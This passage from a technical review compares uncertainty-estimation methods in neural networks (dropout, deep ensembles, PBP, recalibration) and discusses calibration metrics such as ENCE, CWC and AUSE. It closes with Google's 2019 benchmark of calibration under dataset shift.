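Dropout's advantage over PBP came mostly from smaller errors. Its log-likelihoods are within about 0.07 of −(log RMSE + 1.42), the best that Gaussian predictions of constant width can achieve at the same RMSE. There is some evidence from the Boston dataset that dropout itself helped. With the dropout rate set to zero, the RMSE was 3.07 and the log-likelihood was −2.59. Using dropout raised the log-likelihood by 0.13, and the lower RMSE explains only about 0.03 of that.

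The ensembles had the best log-likelihood of the three methods on Boston, Energy, Yacht and Year, but the worst RMSE. On Energy, their RMSE was 2.09. A model with that RMSE and the same predictive width for every input could reach a log-likelihood of at most −2.16, but the ensembles reached −1.38. They must therefore have distinguished easy inputs from hard ones, which neither PBP nor dropout did to any visible extent in this protocol.

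Lakshminarayanan and colleagues attribute the weaker RMSE to training on the NLL instead of the squared error. Under the NLL, the pull of a training row on the predicted mean is its error divided by the predicted variance. An error on a row with a predicted standard deviation of 5 therefore has a twenty-fifth of the effect of the same error on a row with a standard deviation of 1, so rows that look noisy early in training may stay badly fitted. Short training is another possible cause, since each ensemble member had a tenth as many passes over the data as the dropout network.

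The copied dropout column also contained an error. In October 2016 Gal and Ghahramani reported that they had printed their standard errors 4.5 times too large, for example 0.85 instead of 0.19 for the Boston RMSE. The ensemble paper, posted that December, still has the old values. Its own error bars are about as wide. On Concrete, it marks both dropout's 5.23 ± 0.53 and the ensemble's 6.03 ± 0.58 in bold as best results, but not PBP's 5.67 ± 0.09. The factor of 4.5 is close to √20, the ratio of the standard deviation over 20 splits to the standard error of their mean. If the ensemble's error bars are also standard deviations, its RMSE on Concrete was worse than dropout's by more than four combined standard errors.

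### Timed and converged training

Mukhoti and colleagues found two versions of the experiment in the literature. In the "timed setting", researchers train for a fixed number of passes and report the running time, as Hernández-Lobato and Adams did. In the other, they train until the network stops improving. Four newer methods used the second version:

- VMG, a form of variational inference that lets the weights within a layer vary together.
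- HS-BNN, a Bayesian network whose horseshoe prior pushes unneeded weights towards zero.
- PBP-MV, an extension of PBP that also models correlations between weights.
- SGHMC, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that works on small batches of data.

The VMG paper compared its networks, trained to convergence, with dropout results from the timed setting. The HS-BNN and PBP-MV papers then compared their methods only with VMG, and the SGHMC paper used timed results for PBP and an older variational method.

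The rerun covered nine datasets, leaving out Year because tuning on it would have taken too long. Both stages trained dropout for 4,000 passes. The first kept the original search for settings, while the second replaced it with a grid of values for the noise precision and the dropout rate, and chose the best pair on a fifth of the training rows. The grid search also fixed a data leak in the old search, which had shared its settings across all 20 splits, so some rows used to choose them later served as test rows.

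Mukhoti and colleagues describe the timed setting as 40 passes, which is correct for PBP. But dropout had 400 passes in that setting, so their rerun trained it ten times as long, not a hundred times. The table gives RMSE and log-likelihood for six datasets.

| Dataset | Dropout, 400 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes and grid search | VMG | HS-BNN | PBP-MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
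| Boston | 2.97 / −2.46 | 2.83 / −2.40 | 2.90 / −2.40 | 2.70 / −2.46 | 3.32 / −2.54 | 3.11 / −2.54 |
| Concrete | 5.23 / −3.04 | 4.93 / −2.97 | 4.82 / −2.93 | 4.89 / −3.01 | 5.66 / −3.09 | 5.08 / −3.04 |
| Energy | 1.66 / −1.99 | 1.08 / −1.72 | 0.54 / −1.21 | 0.54 / −1.06 | 1.99 / −2.66 | 0.45 / −1.01 |
| Kin8nm | 0.10 / 0.95 | 0.09 / 0.97 | 0.08 / 1.14 | 0.08 / 1.10 | 0.08 / 1.12 | 0.07 / 1.28 |
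| Protein | 4.36 / −2.89 | 4.27 / −2.87 | 4.27 / −2.87 | 4.13 / −2.84 | 4.39 / −2.89 | 3.94 / −2.77 |
| Yacht | 1.11 / −1.55 | 0.70 / −1.38 | 0.67 / −1.25 | 0.71 / −1.30 | 1.58 / −2.33 | 0.81 / −1.64 |

Longer training cut dropout's RMSE by 37% on Yacht and 35% on Energy, but by only 2% on Protein. This difference is probably partly due to the number of weight updates. Gal and Ghahramani updated the weights after every 32 rows, so 400 passes gave about 3,600 updates on Yacht and more than 500,000 on Protein. PBP updates after every row, so it made about 11,000 updates on Yacht in its 40 passes. Yacht was also the only dataset on which PBP had a lower RMSE than dropout in the original comparison.

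Tuning mattered as much as training time on some datasets. Energy's log-likelihood rose by 0.27 with longer training and by another 0.51 with the grid search, and on Kin8nm nearly all of the gain came from the grid search. The search could improve the RMSE as well because, in Gal and Ghahramani's formulation, the noise precision also sets the penalty on large weights:

λ = p l² / (2Nτ),

where p is the probability of keeping a unit, l is a constant that expresses how smooth the function should be, and N is the number of training rows. A poor choice of τ therefore harms the predicted mean as well as the stated uncertainty.

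### Which methods dropout beat

The comparison with VMG shows the change in ranking most clearly. On log-likelihood, dropout networks with 400 passes beat VMG on three of the nine datasets and tied on one. Dropout won on five with 4,000 passes and on seven with the grid search, losing only on Energy and Protein. Tuned dropout also beat HS-BNN on eight of nine, but the 400-pass version had already won on six. The SGHMC paper gave log-likelihoods for only four of these datasets. Dropout was ahead on Boston, Concrete and Wine, but on Yacht the better of two SGHMC variants scored −1.10 against dropout's −1.25.

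PBP-MV stayed slightly ahead overall, with better log-likelihood than tuned dropout on five datasets (Energy, Kin8nm, Naval, Power Plant and Protein) and worse on four (Boston, Concrete, Wine and Yacht). Dropout did better on every dataset with fewer than 1,600 rows except Energy, and PBP-MV did better on all those with more than 8,000. This pattern is more useful for choosing a method than the overall count, and averaging ranks over all nine datasets would hide it.

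Mukhoti and colleagues somewhat overstate dropout's position when they write that it was second only to PBP-MV on the datasets it did not win. VMG also had a better log-likelihood than dropout on Energy and Protein, and HS-BNN had the best log-likelihood on Naval. Mukhoti and colleagues also count Naval among dropout's wins on RMSE, although every converged method's RMSE there rounds to 0.00.

Most of this evidence was available before 2018. Gal and Ghahramani added results for 4,000 passes in the October 2016 update to their paper, including an RMSE of 1.09 on Energy and 0.72 on Yacht. They also tried a second hidden layer, which lowered the RMSE on Protein to 3.62, compared with 3.94 for PBP-MV with one layer.

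### Two different questions

The original dropout results are valid for someone with limited training time, since Gal and Ghahramani chose 400 passes to match PBP's running time. If training time grows in proportion to the number of passes, 4,000 passes on Naval would take about 950 seconds, more than four times as long as PBP. Results at convergence are relevant to someone who can wait and wants the best predictions a method can give. The mistake was to compare a new method at convergence with an old one that had a time limit, because readers can't tell from the table whether a difference comes from the method or from the extra training.

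The 2018 comparison has a weaker form of the same problem. Mukhoti and colleagues reran only dropout and copied the results for VMG, HS-BNN, PBP-MV and SGHMC from their papers. Dropout got a new grid search, which might have improved the other methods too. The splits may also differ, which matters for datasets with a few hundred rows. The copied error bars may not measure the same thing either. For RMSE on the Boston dataset, the error bar is 0.66 for HS-BNN and between 0.13 and 0.19 for the other methods. The rerun therefore shows that the published dropout baseline was too weak, but its ranking of the five methods is less reliable.

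### Copied baselines after 2018

*BALI* (Kurle, Klushyn and Herbrich, November 2024) used the corrected results, but only for dropout. The paper introduced a method that treats each layer of a network as a separate Bayesian linear regression, and tested it on seven of the 2015 datasets. For dropout, it used what it calls the "author's implementation with improved results", and the figures, such as 0.666 on Yacht and 4.274 on Protein, agree with the tuned 2018 rerun. The PBP figures came from the original PBP paper, so PBP's RMSE of 1.804 on Energy is the 2015 result after 40 passes.

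BALI made 20,000 passes over the Energy training set, with one update per pass. Its RMSE was 0.451, a quarter of PBP's but only 16% below dropout's 0.539. Kurle and colleagues state where each baseline came from but do not mention that PBP had only 40 passes, so a reader could easily attribute the fourfold gap entirely to the methods. It is unclear how much PBP would gain from longer training, because it had already made about 28,000 small updates on Energy and its variances can become too small after many passes. PBP's log-likelihood on Protein also seems to have been miscopied, as −2.896 instead of −2.973.

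Even the improved dropout baseline had a badly set noise level on Energy, where its log-likelihood was −1.212 and BALI's was −0.610. Dropout could have scored about −0.80 with the best constant standard deviation, given its RMSE of 0.539. The noise level therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6 gap, and BALI's smaller errors for less than 0.2. Dropout's score is consistent with a standard deviation of about 1.2, more than twice its typical error. A finer search over the noise level alone would probably have removed most of BALI's lead in log-likelihood on this dataset. One paper can't show how common such poor tuning of baselines is.

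Running every method in the same code avoids copied numbers. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) does this for Boston and Concrete, using a software library of the same name. It uses networks with 50 hidden units and averages the results over five runs. Besides RMSE and NLL, it reports a quantile calibration error, which measures how far the predicted quantiles are from the observed frequencies. Lower is better in every column.

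| Method | Boston: RMSE / calibration error / NLL | Concrete: RMSE / calibration error / NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction only | 2.225 / – / – | 5.279 / – / – |
| One network with mean and variance | 2.322 / 0.051 / −0.134 | 5.693 / 0.022 / 0.134 |
| Variational inference | 2.242 / 0.035 / −0.047 | 5.687 / 0.022 / 0.122 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.262 / 0.079 / −0.074 | 5.948 / 0.048 / 0.251 |
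| Deep ensemble of five | 2.040 / 0.071 / −0.139 | 5.672 / 0.018 / 0.093 |

The NLLs are rescaled, so they can't be compared with those in the older tables. The RMSEs are also hard to compare across papers. On Boston, every method in this table has an RMSE below 2.33, while the middle half of the RMSEs from Gal and Ghahramani's 20 splits ranged from 2.45 to 3.35. The test rows here were probably easier.

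Deep ensembles had the best NLL on both datasets, but their lead over a single network on Boston was only 0.005, and the table has no standard errors. Their calibration error on Boston was twice that of variational inference. On Concrete, the network that made only point predictions had the lowest RMSE, which Lafage and colleagues take as a sign that learning the variance jointly with the mean can make the mean less accurate. The 2016 ensembles had the same weakness on this dataset.

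Dropout did worse than the single network on NLL and calibration error, although tuning had made it competitive in 2018. Lafage and colleagues fixed the dropout rate at 10% and averaged ten predictions, whereas Gal and Ghahramani had used at most 5% because the networks were so small. The shared code removes differences in data handling and scoring, but choosing the dropout rate in advance can still put the method at a disadvantage.

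## Recalibrated regression and the disagreement among calibration metrics

Researchers can correct a badly set noise level, such as dropout's on the Energy dataset, after training and without changing the network. *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) proposed one of the first general methods for doing this in regression, and a calibration error to measure its effect. Both became widely used. Later work found that this error can be near zero for a model whose uncertainty is useless, and that the alternative measures often give conflicting results.

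### How quantile recalibration works

Quantile recalibration builds on the calibration check described earlier for the simulated weather forecasts. For each held-out point, the researcher evaluates the model's cumulative distribution F at the true value. A result of 0.7 means that the model put 70% of its probability at or below that value. If the model is calibrated, 10% of the results are at or below 0.1, half are at or below 0.5, and so on for every level. The calibration error adds up the squared gaps at m chosen levels:

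calibration error = (p₁ − p̂₁)² + … + (pₘ − p̂ₘ)²,

where pⱼ is a stated probability and p̂ⱼ is the share of results at or below it. In this example, an overconfident model has 200 held-out points and four levels.

| Stated probability | Results at or below it | Observed share | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 20% | 0.0100 |
| 30% | 72 | 36% | 0.0036 |
| 70% | 128 | 64% | 0.0036 |
| 90% | 160 | 80% | 0.0100 |

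The calibration error is 0.0272. To correct it, Kuleshov and colleagues fit a map R from stated to observed probabilities and replace F with R(F). They recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases. Here R maps 90% to 80%, so the model's old 90th percentile becomes its 80th.

Suppose the model predicts a Gaussian with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. Before recalibration, its 90th percentile is 62.8. If R is linear between the levels, it maps a stated 95% to 90%, so the recalibrated 90th percentile is the original 95th, 66.4. The lower end of the 80% interval moves from 37.2 to 33.6 in the same way, and the interval becomes 28% wider. The error on these 200 points is now zero by construction, so only new data can test the correction. If the observed shares on new data were 12%, 31%, 68% and 91%, the error would be 0.001.

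### The test on eight datasets

Kuleshov and colleagues used eight UCI datasets with 194 to 8,192 rows and averaged the results over five random splits. They recalibrated a network that used Monte Carlo dropout and compared it with a deep ensemble of five networks and with concrete dropout, which learns the dropout rate during training. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error as a fraction, then the calibration error.

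| Dataset | Percentage error: network / concrete dropout / ensemble | Calibration error: network before / network after / concrete dropout / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Mpg | 0.091 / 0.081 / 0.079 | 0.102 / 0.021 / 0.068 / 0.087 |
| Auto | 0.027 / 0.009 / 0.014 | 0.205 / 0.017 / 0.103 / 0.242 |
| Crime | 0.086 / 0.084 / 0.082 | 0.070 / 0.015 / 0.182 / 0.050 |
| Kinematics | 0.110 / 0.097 / 0.107 | 0.043 / 0.016 / 0.228 / 0.027 |
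| Stocks | 0.020 / 0.011 / 0.013 | 0.183 / 0.024 / 0.039 / 0.229 |
| Cpu | 0.351 / 0.294 / 0.319 | 0.163 / 0.065 / 0.166 / 0.147 |
| Bank | 0.395 / 0.410 / 0.390 | 0.134 / 0.057 / 0.177 / 0.126 |
| Wine | 0.097 / 0.099 / 0.099 | 0.096 / 0.028 / 0.207 / 0.096 |

Recalibration cut the dropout network's average calibration error from 0.125 to 0.030 and made it better calibrated than the other two methods on every dataset. Recalibration does not change the point prediction, so accuracy did not improve, and the ensemble was more accurate than the network on seven of the eight datasets. Kuleshov and colleagues did not recalibrate the other two methods, although recalibration works on any model. The table is therefore good evidence for recalibration, but not for choosing a dropout network over an ensemble.

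The table also has no measure of sharpness, so it does not show how much wider the intervals became. For Bayesian linear regression, recalibration lowered the error on six datasets and raised it slightly on Mpg and Bank. One possible reason for the increases is that Kuleshov and colleagues fitted the map on the training rows, where a model's errors are usually smaller than on new data. They advise using separate data but saw no significant overfitting.

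They also used the Make3D dataset to recalibrate a network that estimates the depth of every pixel in a photograph. The calibration error fell from 0.055 to 0.024. This error is a sum of squared gaps between stated and observed probabilities, so the 56% drop means the typical gap shrank by only about a third.

A simulation of grocery ordering tested whether better calibration helps decisions. Ordering with recalibrated sales forecasts earned $61,690 per store, compared with $60,894 for the ensemble's forecasts and $60,082 for concrete dropout's. The simulation didn't test the same network without recalibration, so the 1–3% gain may come partly from the network.

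### Calibrated but uninformative

As Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledged, a model that ignores its inputs can still be calibrated. Levi, Gispan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating and Calibrating Uncertainty Prediction in Regression Tasks*, showed that even random uncertainty can pass the test. In their proof, the target y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. For each input, the model draws an unrelated number z from the same Gaussian. It then predicts a Cauchy distribution (a bell shape with very heavy tails) centred on 0 with width |z|. The ratio of two independent draws from this Gaussian follows a standard Cauchy distribution, and so does y/|z|. The stated probabilities are therefore exactly right at every level, although the widths contain no information about the errors.

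Their experiment had the same outcome. They trained a network on 50,000 simulated points whose noise grew with the input, and gave each prediction a random standard deviation between 1 and 10. After recalibration on 6,000 other points, the observed frequencies matched the stated ones almost perfectly. R applies the same correction to every input, so it can fix the overall frequencies but not an incorrect ranking of easy and hard cases.

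The errors may also be concentrated in particular groups. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, describe a model whose predicted median is always too high for men and too low for women, although half of all outcomes still fall below it. A bank that used such a model to predict credit risk could unfairly refuse loans to one group. Checking calibration separately for each group exposes this fault if the groups are chosen in advance and recorded in the data.

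Calibration for each individual input would be even stronger, but Zhao and colleagues prove that no finite dataset can verify it for a deterministic model. They randomise the forecasts instead, which makes individual calibration attainable. This form of calibration means less, however, because averaging the random forecasts removes it.

Averaging over datasets can hide errors too. Coverage of 90% on one dataset and 100% on another averages to 95%, exactly the target for a 95% interval. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) avoids this by taking the absolute coverage error in each test fold before averaging.

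### Checking calibration locally

Levi and colleagues proposed the expected normalised calibration error (ENCE), which tests confident and unconfident predictions separately. The researcher sorts the test points by predicted standard deviation and divides them into N groups of equal size. Each group has an RMSE and a root mean variance (RMV), the square root of its average predicted variance:

ENCE = (1/N) Σ |RMV − RMSE| / RMV.

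Suppose a model predicts a standard deviation of 2 for a random half of the inputs and 4 for the rest, while the RMSE is 3 in both halves. Over all points, the RMV is 3.16, about 5% above the RMSE. With each half as a group, the ENCE is ½ × (1/2 + 1/4) = 0.375, or 37.5%.

A model can have an ENCE of zero even if it predicts the same standard deviation for every input, as long as that value equals its overall RMSE. Levi and colleagues therefore also report how much the predicted standard deviations vary. But low variation is correct when the noise is constant, so this measure alone is not enough to rank models.

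They tested recalibration on an object detector that predicts the position and size of boxes around cars and people in road scenes. Before recalibration, the ENCE was between 12.6% and 25.4% for the four box coordinates. Multiplying all the standard deviations for a coordinate by one factor, between 1.1 and 1.2, reduced the ENCE to 4.7–8.4%. One factor per coordinate was enough because the detector's standard deviations already rose with its errors. Kuleshov and colleagues' quantile recalibration gave an ENCE of 3.9–12.6%, and each method was better on two coordinates. Quantile recalibration can thus be useful even though its calibration error is a weak test.

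ENCE also depends on the number of groups. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ENCE, because the RMSE of each group varies by chance. Pernot (2023) found in *Properties of the ENCE and other MAD-based calibration metrics* that this chance component grows with the square root of the number of groups. With 5,000 points in 36 groups, it is about 5%. The same calculation gives about 8% for 500 points in ten groups and roughly 30% for a Yacht test set of 31 rows.

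Pernot suggests computing the ENCE for several numbers of groups and extending the trend back to zero. For 13,885 predictions of molecular energies, this left an error of about 2%, whereas the original study had reported 5%. He also found that a few extreme errors can inflate the ENCE.

Two papers may use the name ENCE for different formulas. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) compares variances instead of their square roots, which would raise the ENCE in the two-group example from 0.375 to 0.84.

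Despite these limits, ENCE is now commonly used alongside average calibration. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of optical pulse signals, uses it because whole-dataset measures do not test whether individual uncertainties are right. *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes ENCE, coverage-based errors and the CRPS for the same kind of data.

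### What better calibration costs

Dheur and Ben Taieb (2023), in *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression*, measured calibration, sharpness and proper scores on 57 tabular datasets. They trained on 65% of the rows, reserved 15% for recalibration, and repeated everything on five random splits. Their calibration error is the average absolute gap between stated and observed probabilities. They compared three approaches:

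- Quantile recalibration, with three ways of drawing the map R.
- Conformal prediction, for networks that output quantiles.
- Regularisation, which adds a penalty for miscalibration to the training loss and needs no separate data.

Recalibration and conformal prediction gave the lowest calibration error for every type of network. Regularisation came next, and the uncorrected networks were last. The drawbacks depended on what the network predicted and how it was trained.

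| Network | Recalibration or conformal prediction | Regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of three Gaussians, trained on NLL | Best calibration, but worse CRPS | Almost no loss in CRPS, NLL or sharpness |
| Mixture of three Gaussians, trained on CRPS | Best calibration, and sharper than the penalties based on calibration error | Those penalties widened the predictions; an entropy-based penalty had little effect on CRPS or NLL |
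| 64 quantiles | Best calibration and better CRPS, but wider predictions | Sharper with one of the penalties, but worse calibration and CRPS |

Regularisation raised the CRPS only slightly, partly because Dheur and Ben Taieb chose the strength of each penalty so that the CRPS rose by at most 10% on validation data. They set no such limit for recalibration. They report standardised differences, so the results don't show how many units wider the intervals became.

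The shape of R also affects the NLL. A step-shaped map makes the NLL infinite, because the new distribution has no density between the steps. Joining the points with straight lines still raises the NLL considerably, while a smooth curve raises it much less.

Dheur and Ben Taieb also prove that quantile recalibration, with a small change, is a form of conformal prediction. With 99 calibration points, the recalibrated 90th percentile is the original percentile whose level equals the 90th smallest value of F on those points. Recalibration therefore has the conformal coverage guarantee, which probably explains why the two approaches do equally well on calibration.

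This guarantee requires held-out data. Fitting the map on the training rows, as Kuleshov and colleagues did, left more rows for training the network and gave sharper predictions, but calibration was significantly worse. It was still better than with regularisation. Combining regularisation with recalibration did not significantly improve calibration and tended to worsen the other scores.

### Conflicting verdicts on the same recalibration

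Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, tested the metrics themselves. Their study, published in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, applied 13 metrics to deep ensembles on 16 real datasets and ten synthetic ones without noise. One of the metrics was the coverage width-based criterion (CWC). For 95% intervals, let W be the mean interval width divided by the range of the target. Then

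CWC = W if coverage is at least 95%, and otherwise W × (1 + e^(−50 × (coverage − 0.95))).

Coverage of 94.9% roughly doubles the score, and coverage of 90% multiplies it by 13. The metric's inventors chose the constant 50.

Wibbeke and colleagues first ranked the datasets by each metric. NLL, CRPS and the interval score gave similar rankings. Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error, ENCE and two related measures also agreed with each other, but they partly reversed the order. This disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that any of the metrics is faulty, because a perfectly calibrated model has a worse CRPS on noisy data than on clean data. A proper score and a calibration error should therefore often rank datasets differently.

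The recalibration test is more troubling because it compares the same model on the same data. Wibbeke and colleagues applied four recalibration methods, including quantile recalibration and variance scaling, to the real datasets and counted only metric changes of more than 3%. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one metric improved and another got worse. Researchers could therefore make most recalibration methods look successful by choosing the metric after seeing the results.

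To find out which metrics were right, they simulated predictions with correct standard deviations and then introduced errors. In the hardest case, they multiplied the predictions by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 down to 0.9. A metric passed if it worsened by at least 3%. CWC was the most reliable over 100 repetitions, followed by ENCE and a similar measure based on variances. Among the proper scores, only the NLL usually passed. The calibration error and related metrics improved on about half the datasets, as one would expect when overstated and understated uncertainties cancel in the average.

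However, the 3% rule puts proper scores at a disadvantage. If a Gaussian model understates every standard deviation by 10%, its expected CRPS rises by 0.3% and its 95% interval score by about 2%, because most of each score comes from unavoidable noise. ENCE starts near zero, so the same error multiplies it many times. The test therefore measures relative change more than a metric's ability to rank two models correctly.

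Multiplying all predictions by 0.9, another of the errors Wibbeke and colleagues introduced, did not always make the predictions worse. They found that most proper scores improved and considered this wrong. But they had drawn each prediction at random around the true value y with standard deviation σ. Shrinking it changes the expected squared error from σ² to 0.81σ² + 0.01y², which is lower whenever σ exceeds about 23% of y, so the scores should improve on such points.

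Wibbeke and colleagues recommend ENCE as the practical choice because it detects faults in the mean and the uncertainty and examines groups of predictions separately. They consider CWC more reliable but note that it covers only one confidence level and can miss local errors that cancel out. CWC also rewards the narrowest intervals that reach the target coverage, which was the wrong choice in Gneiting and Raftery's volatility simulation. ENCE's advantage of having no settings is overstated, given Pernot's results on the number of groups. On small datasets all the metrics were unstable, and Wibbeke and colleagues advise using at least 500 to 1,000 points.

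### A different recommendation

Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, had instead favoured Kuleshov and colleagues' calibration error after comparing it with the NLL, Spearman's rank correlation between uncertainty and error, and the area under the sparsification error curve (AUSE). Sparsification removes the most uncertain predictions first and plots the mean error of the rest. AUSE is the area between this curve and the best possible one, which comes from removing the largest errors first. For example, with errors of 1, 2, 3 and 6, removing the largest lowers the mean from 3 to 2. If the most uncertain prediction has the error of 1, removing it raises the mean to 3.67.

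The study trained a deep ensemble and an energy-based model, which can predict distributions with several peaks, on four simulated datasets. Because the true distribution was known, it could be scored alongside the two models. Lower scores are better in every column.

| Dataset | AUSE: ensemble / energy-based / truth | Calibration error: ensemble / energy-based / truth | NLL: ensemble / energy-based / truth |
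|---|---|---|---|
| Constant noise | 0.592 / 0.571 / 0.592 | 0.0023 / 0.0032 / 0.0003 | −0.88 / −0.86 / −0.90 |
| Varying noise | 0.233 / 0.242 / 0.231 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 / 0.0001 | −0.11 / −0.10 / −0.15 |
| Two peaks | 0.007 / 0.582 / 0.518 | 0.0229 / 0.0018 / 0.0001 | 0.81 / −0.65 / −0.79 |
| Gap in the training inputs | 0.602 / 1.389 / 0.545 | 0.0145 / 0.0298 / 0.0001 | 36.4 / 31.2 / −1.59 |

On the two-peak data, the ensemble predicted the midpoint, where almost no values occur, but had a nearly perfect AUSE. Its standard deviation matched the distance from the midpoint to either peak, and therefore the size of its error. So AUSE is useful for finding predictions that need review, but not for judging the predicted distribution. On the data with a gap, the ensemble had the better calibration error, but the energy-based model had the better NLL.

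Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues preferred the calibration error because it stabilized with the fewest test points and has a clear best value of zero. But in their experiment on stereo images, which estimates distance from the shift between two camera views, the calibration error improved from 0.266 to 0.169 as added noise raised the average error from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels, while the NLL got worse.

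They advise against rank correlation because it was large on small test sets and fell towards zero as the test sets grew. The values near zero are probably miscalculated. One model has an AUSE of 0.007, which is possible only if its uncertainties rank the errors almost perfectly, yet its reported correlation is −0.04. On the varying-noise data, the formula for the noise implies a correlation of about 0.5 for the true distribution, but the paper reports 0.03. Wibbeke and colleagues left rank correlation out of their benchmark because of this advice. Rank correlation may still be a useful complement to ENCE, since it tests the order of the uncertainties and ENCE tests their size. The atomistic study uses both for this reason.

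The two recommendations differ mainly because the researchers valued different properties. The calibration error is stable on small test sets because it pools all the points, but pooling also lets opposite errors cancel. ENCE avoids much of this cancellation but needs more data. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues did not test ENCE or CWC, and Wibbeke and colleagues did not test AUSE, so neither study shows which of these metrics is best. For comparing models on one dataset, the safest choice is to report a proper score and use the calibration measures to diagnose what is wrong.

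Even a proper score may not suit a particular use. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) consider a user who can accept a prediction or pass the case to an expert. The user's loss is the squared error if they accept, and a fixed amount λ if they ask the expert. The best rule is to accept when the predicted variance is at most λ. They prove that no weighting of the possible values of λ makes calibration errors rank models consistently by the resulting loss. The NLL does correspond to a weighting, but it is proportional to 1/λ² and so emphasises values of λ near zero. A user who knows the likely range of λ can instead average the actual loss over that range.

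## Google's 2019 benchmark of calibration under shift

Recalibration relies on held-out data, so it can be trusted only while new inputs resemble that data. Most of the tests described so far could not reveal a failure of this kind, because their test rows came from the same source as their training rows. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, looked for such failures in classifiers. The researchers, from Google and DeepMind, trained networks on ordinary data and then measured their calibration on progressively altered versions of the test sets. (Comparable tests for regression came later.)

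### The methods and the altered data

The benchmark compares seven methods:

- A plain network.
- The same network with temperature scaling.
- Monte Carlo dropout.
- A deep ensemble of ten networks.
- Variational inference.
- Dropout before the last layer only.
- Variational inference in the last layer only.

Ovadia and colleagues ran all the methods in their own code, so none of the baseline results in the table are copied from other papers. Except on ImageNet, they used an automatic search to choose settings such as the learning rate and dropout rate by validation log-likelihood.

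The main image datasets were CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger ones in 1,000 classes. The benchmark applied 16 types of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. A smaller experiment used rotated and shifted handwritten digits from MNIST.

The advertising data from Criteo contain 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs. The task is to predict whether a user clicks on an advertisement. Categories in such data appear and disappear over time. To imitate this, Ovadia and colleagues gave each categorical value a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one, and repeated the test at increasing probabilities.

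For text, they trained a network on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested it on the other ten topics and on unrelated sentences. None of the ten topics it learned is correct for these inputs, so the researchers could only check whether the network became less confident.

### Why a temperature fitted on clean data fails later

For raw scores z, called logits, and a temperature T, temperature scaling gives

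probability of class i = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T).

A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The researcher picks the T that gives the lowest NLL on validation data.

Suppose a two-class network gives its preferred class a logit 3 higher than the other on every clean image, so its confidence is 95%. If it is right 90% of the time, temperature scaling with T = 1.37 lowers its confidence to 90%, which matches its accuracy. Suppose blur then reduces the logit difference to 2.5 and the accuracy to 65%. With the same T, the confidence is 86%, which is 21 points too high. Without temperature scaling, it would be 92%, or 27 points too high. A T of about 4 would correct the confidence on the blurred images, but finding that value requires labelled blurred images.

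In this example the old temperature still helps a little, because the network was overconfident on clean images too. If a network is underconfident on clean data, the fitted T is below 1 and raises confidence on every image, including corrupted ones, where confidence may already be too high.

An ensemble can adjust its confidence for each input, because its members tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, and averaging conflicting predictions lowers confidence.

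### Results on corrupted images

The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the corrupted test sets, and the median Brier score. Lower is better in every column.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE: median / upper quartile | CIFAR-10 Brier | ImageNet ECE: median / upper quartile | ImageNet Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.425 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.392 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.726 |
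| Dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.349 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.754 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.299 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.667 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | 0.363 | – | – |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.416 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.431 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.766 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling cut the plain network's median ECE by 61% but its upper quartile by only 38%. The ensemble cut the median by 71% and the upper quartile by 62%. Dropout had the lowest median, but its upper quartile was almost the same as temperature scaling's, so the ensemble was the only method with a clear advantage on the worst-affected sets. The ensemble also had the highest accuracy under shift, which contributes to its better Brier scores.

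Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently outperformed temperature scaling and the last-layer methods. Their ImageNet figures support this for ECE but not for the proper scores. Dropout's median Brier score and median NLL (3.05 against 2.91) were both worse than the plain network's. Skipping tuning on ImageNet may have hurt dropout, since its results depend heavily on the dropout rate.

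The last-layer methods barely improved on the plain network on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout roughly matched temperature scaling on both measures, which is better than the paper's summary suggests.

### Exceptions on digits and advertisements

On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the clean test set but by far the best Brier score on strongly rotated or shifted digits. It was less confident than the other methods and made fewer confident mistakes. This lead did not carry over to larger problems. For CIFAR-10, the researchers had to remove part of the usual network design and apply the method to only some layers. They struggled to get it working on ImageNet and the text network, and training failed on Criteo.

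The table gives medians over the levels of shift on Criteo.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.097 | 0.385 | 0.788 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.391 | 0.829 |
| Dropout | 0.085 | 0.373 | 0.577 |
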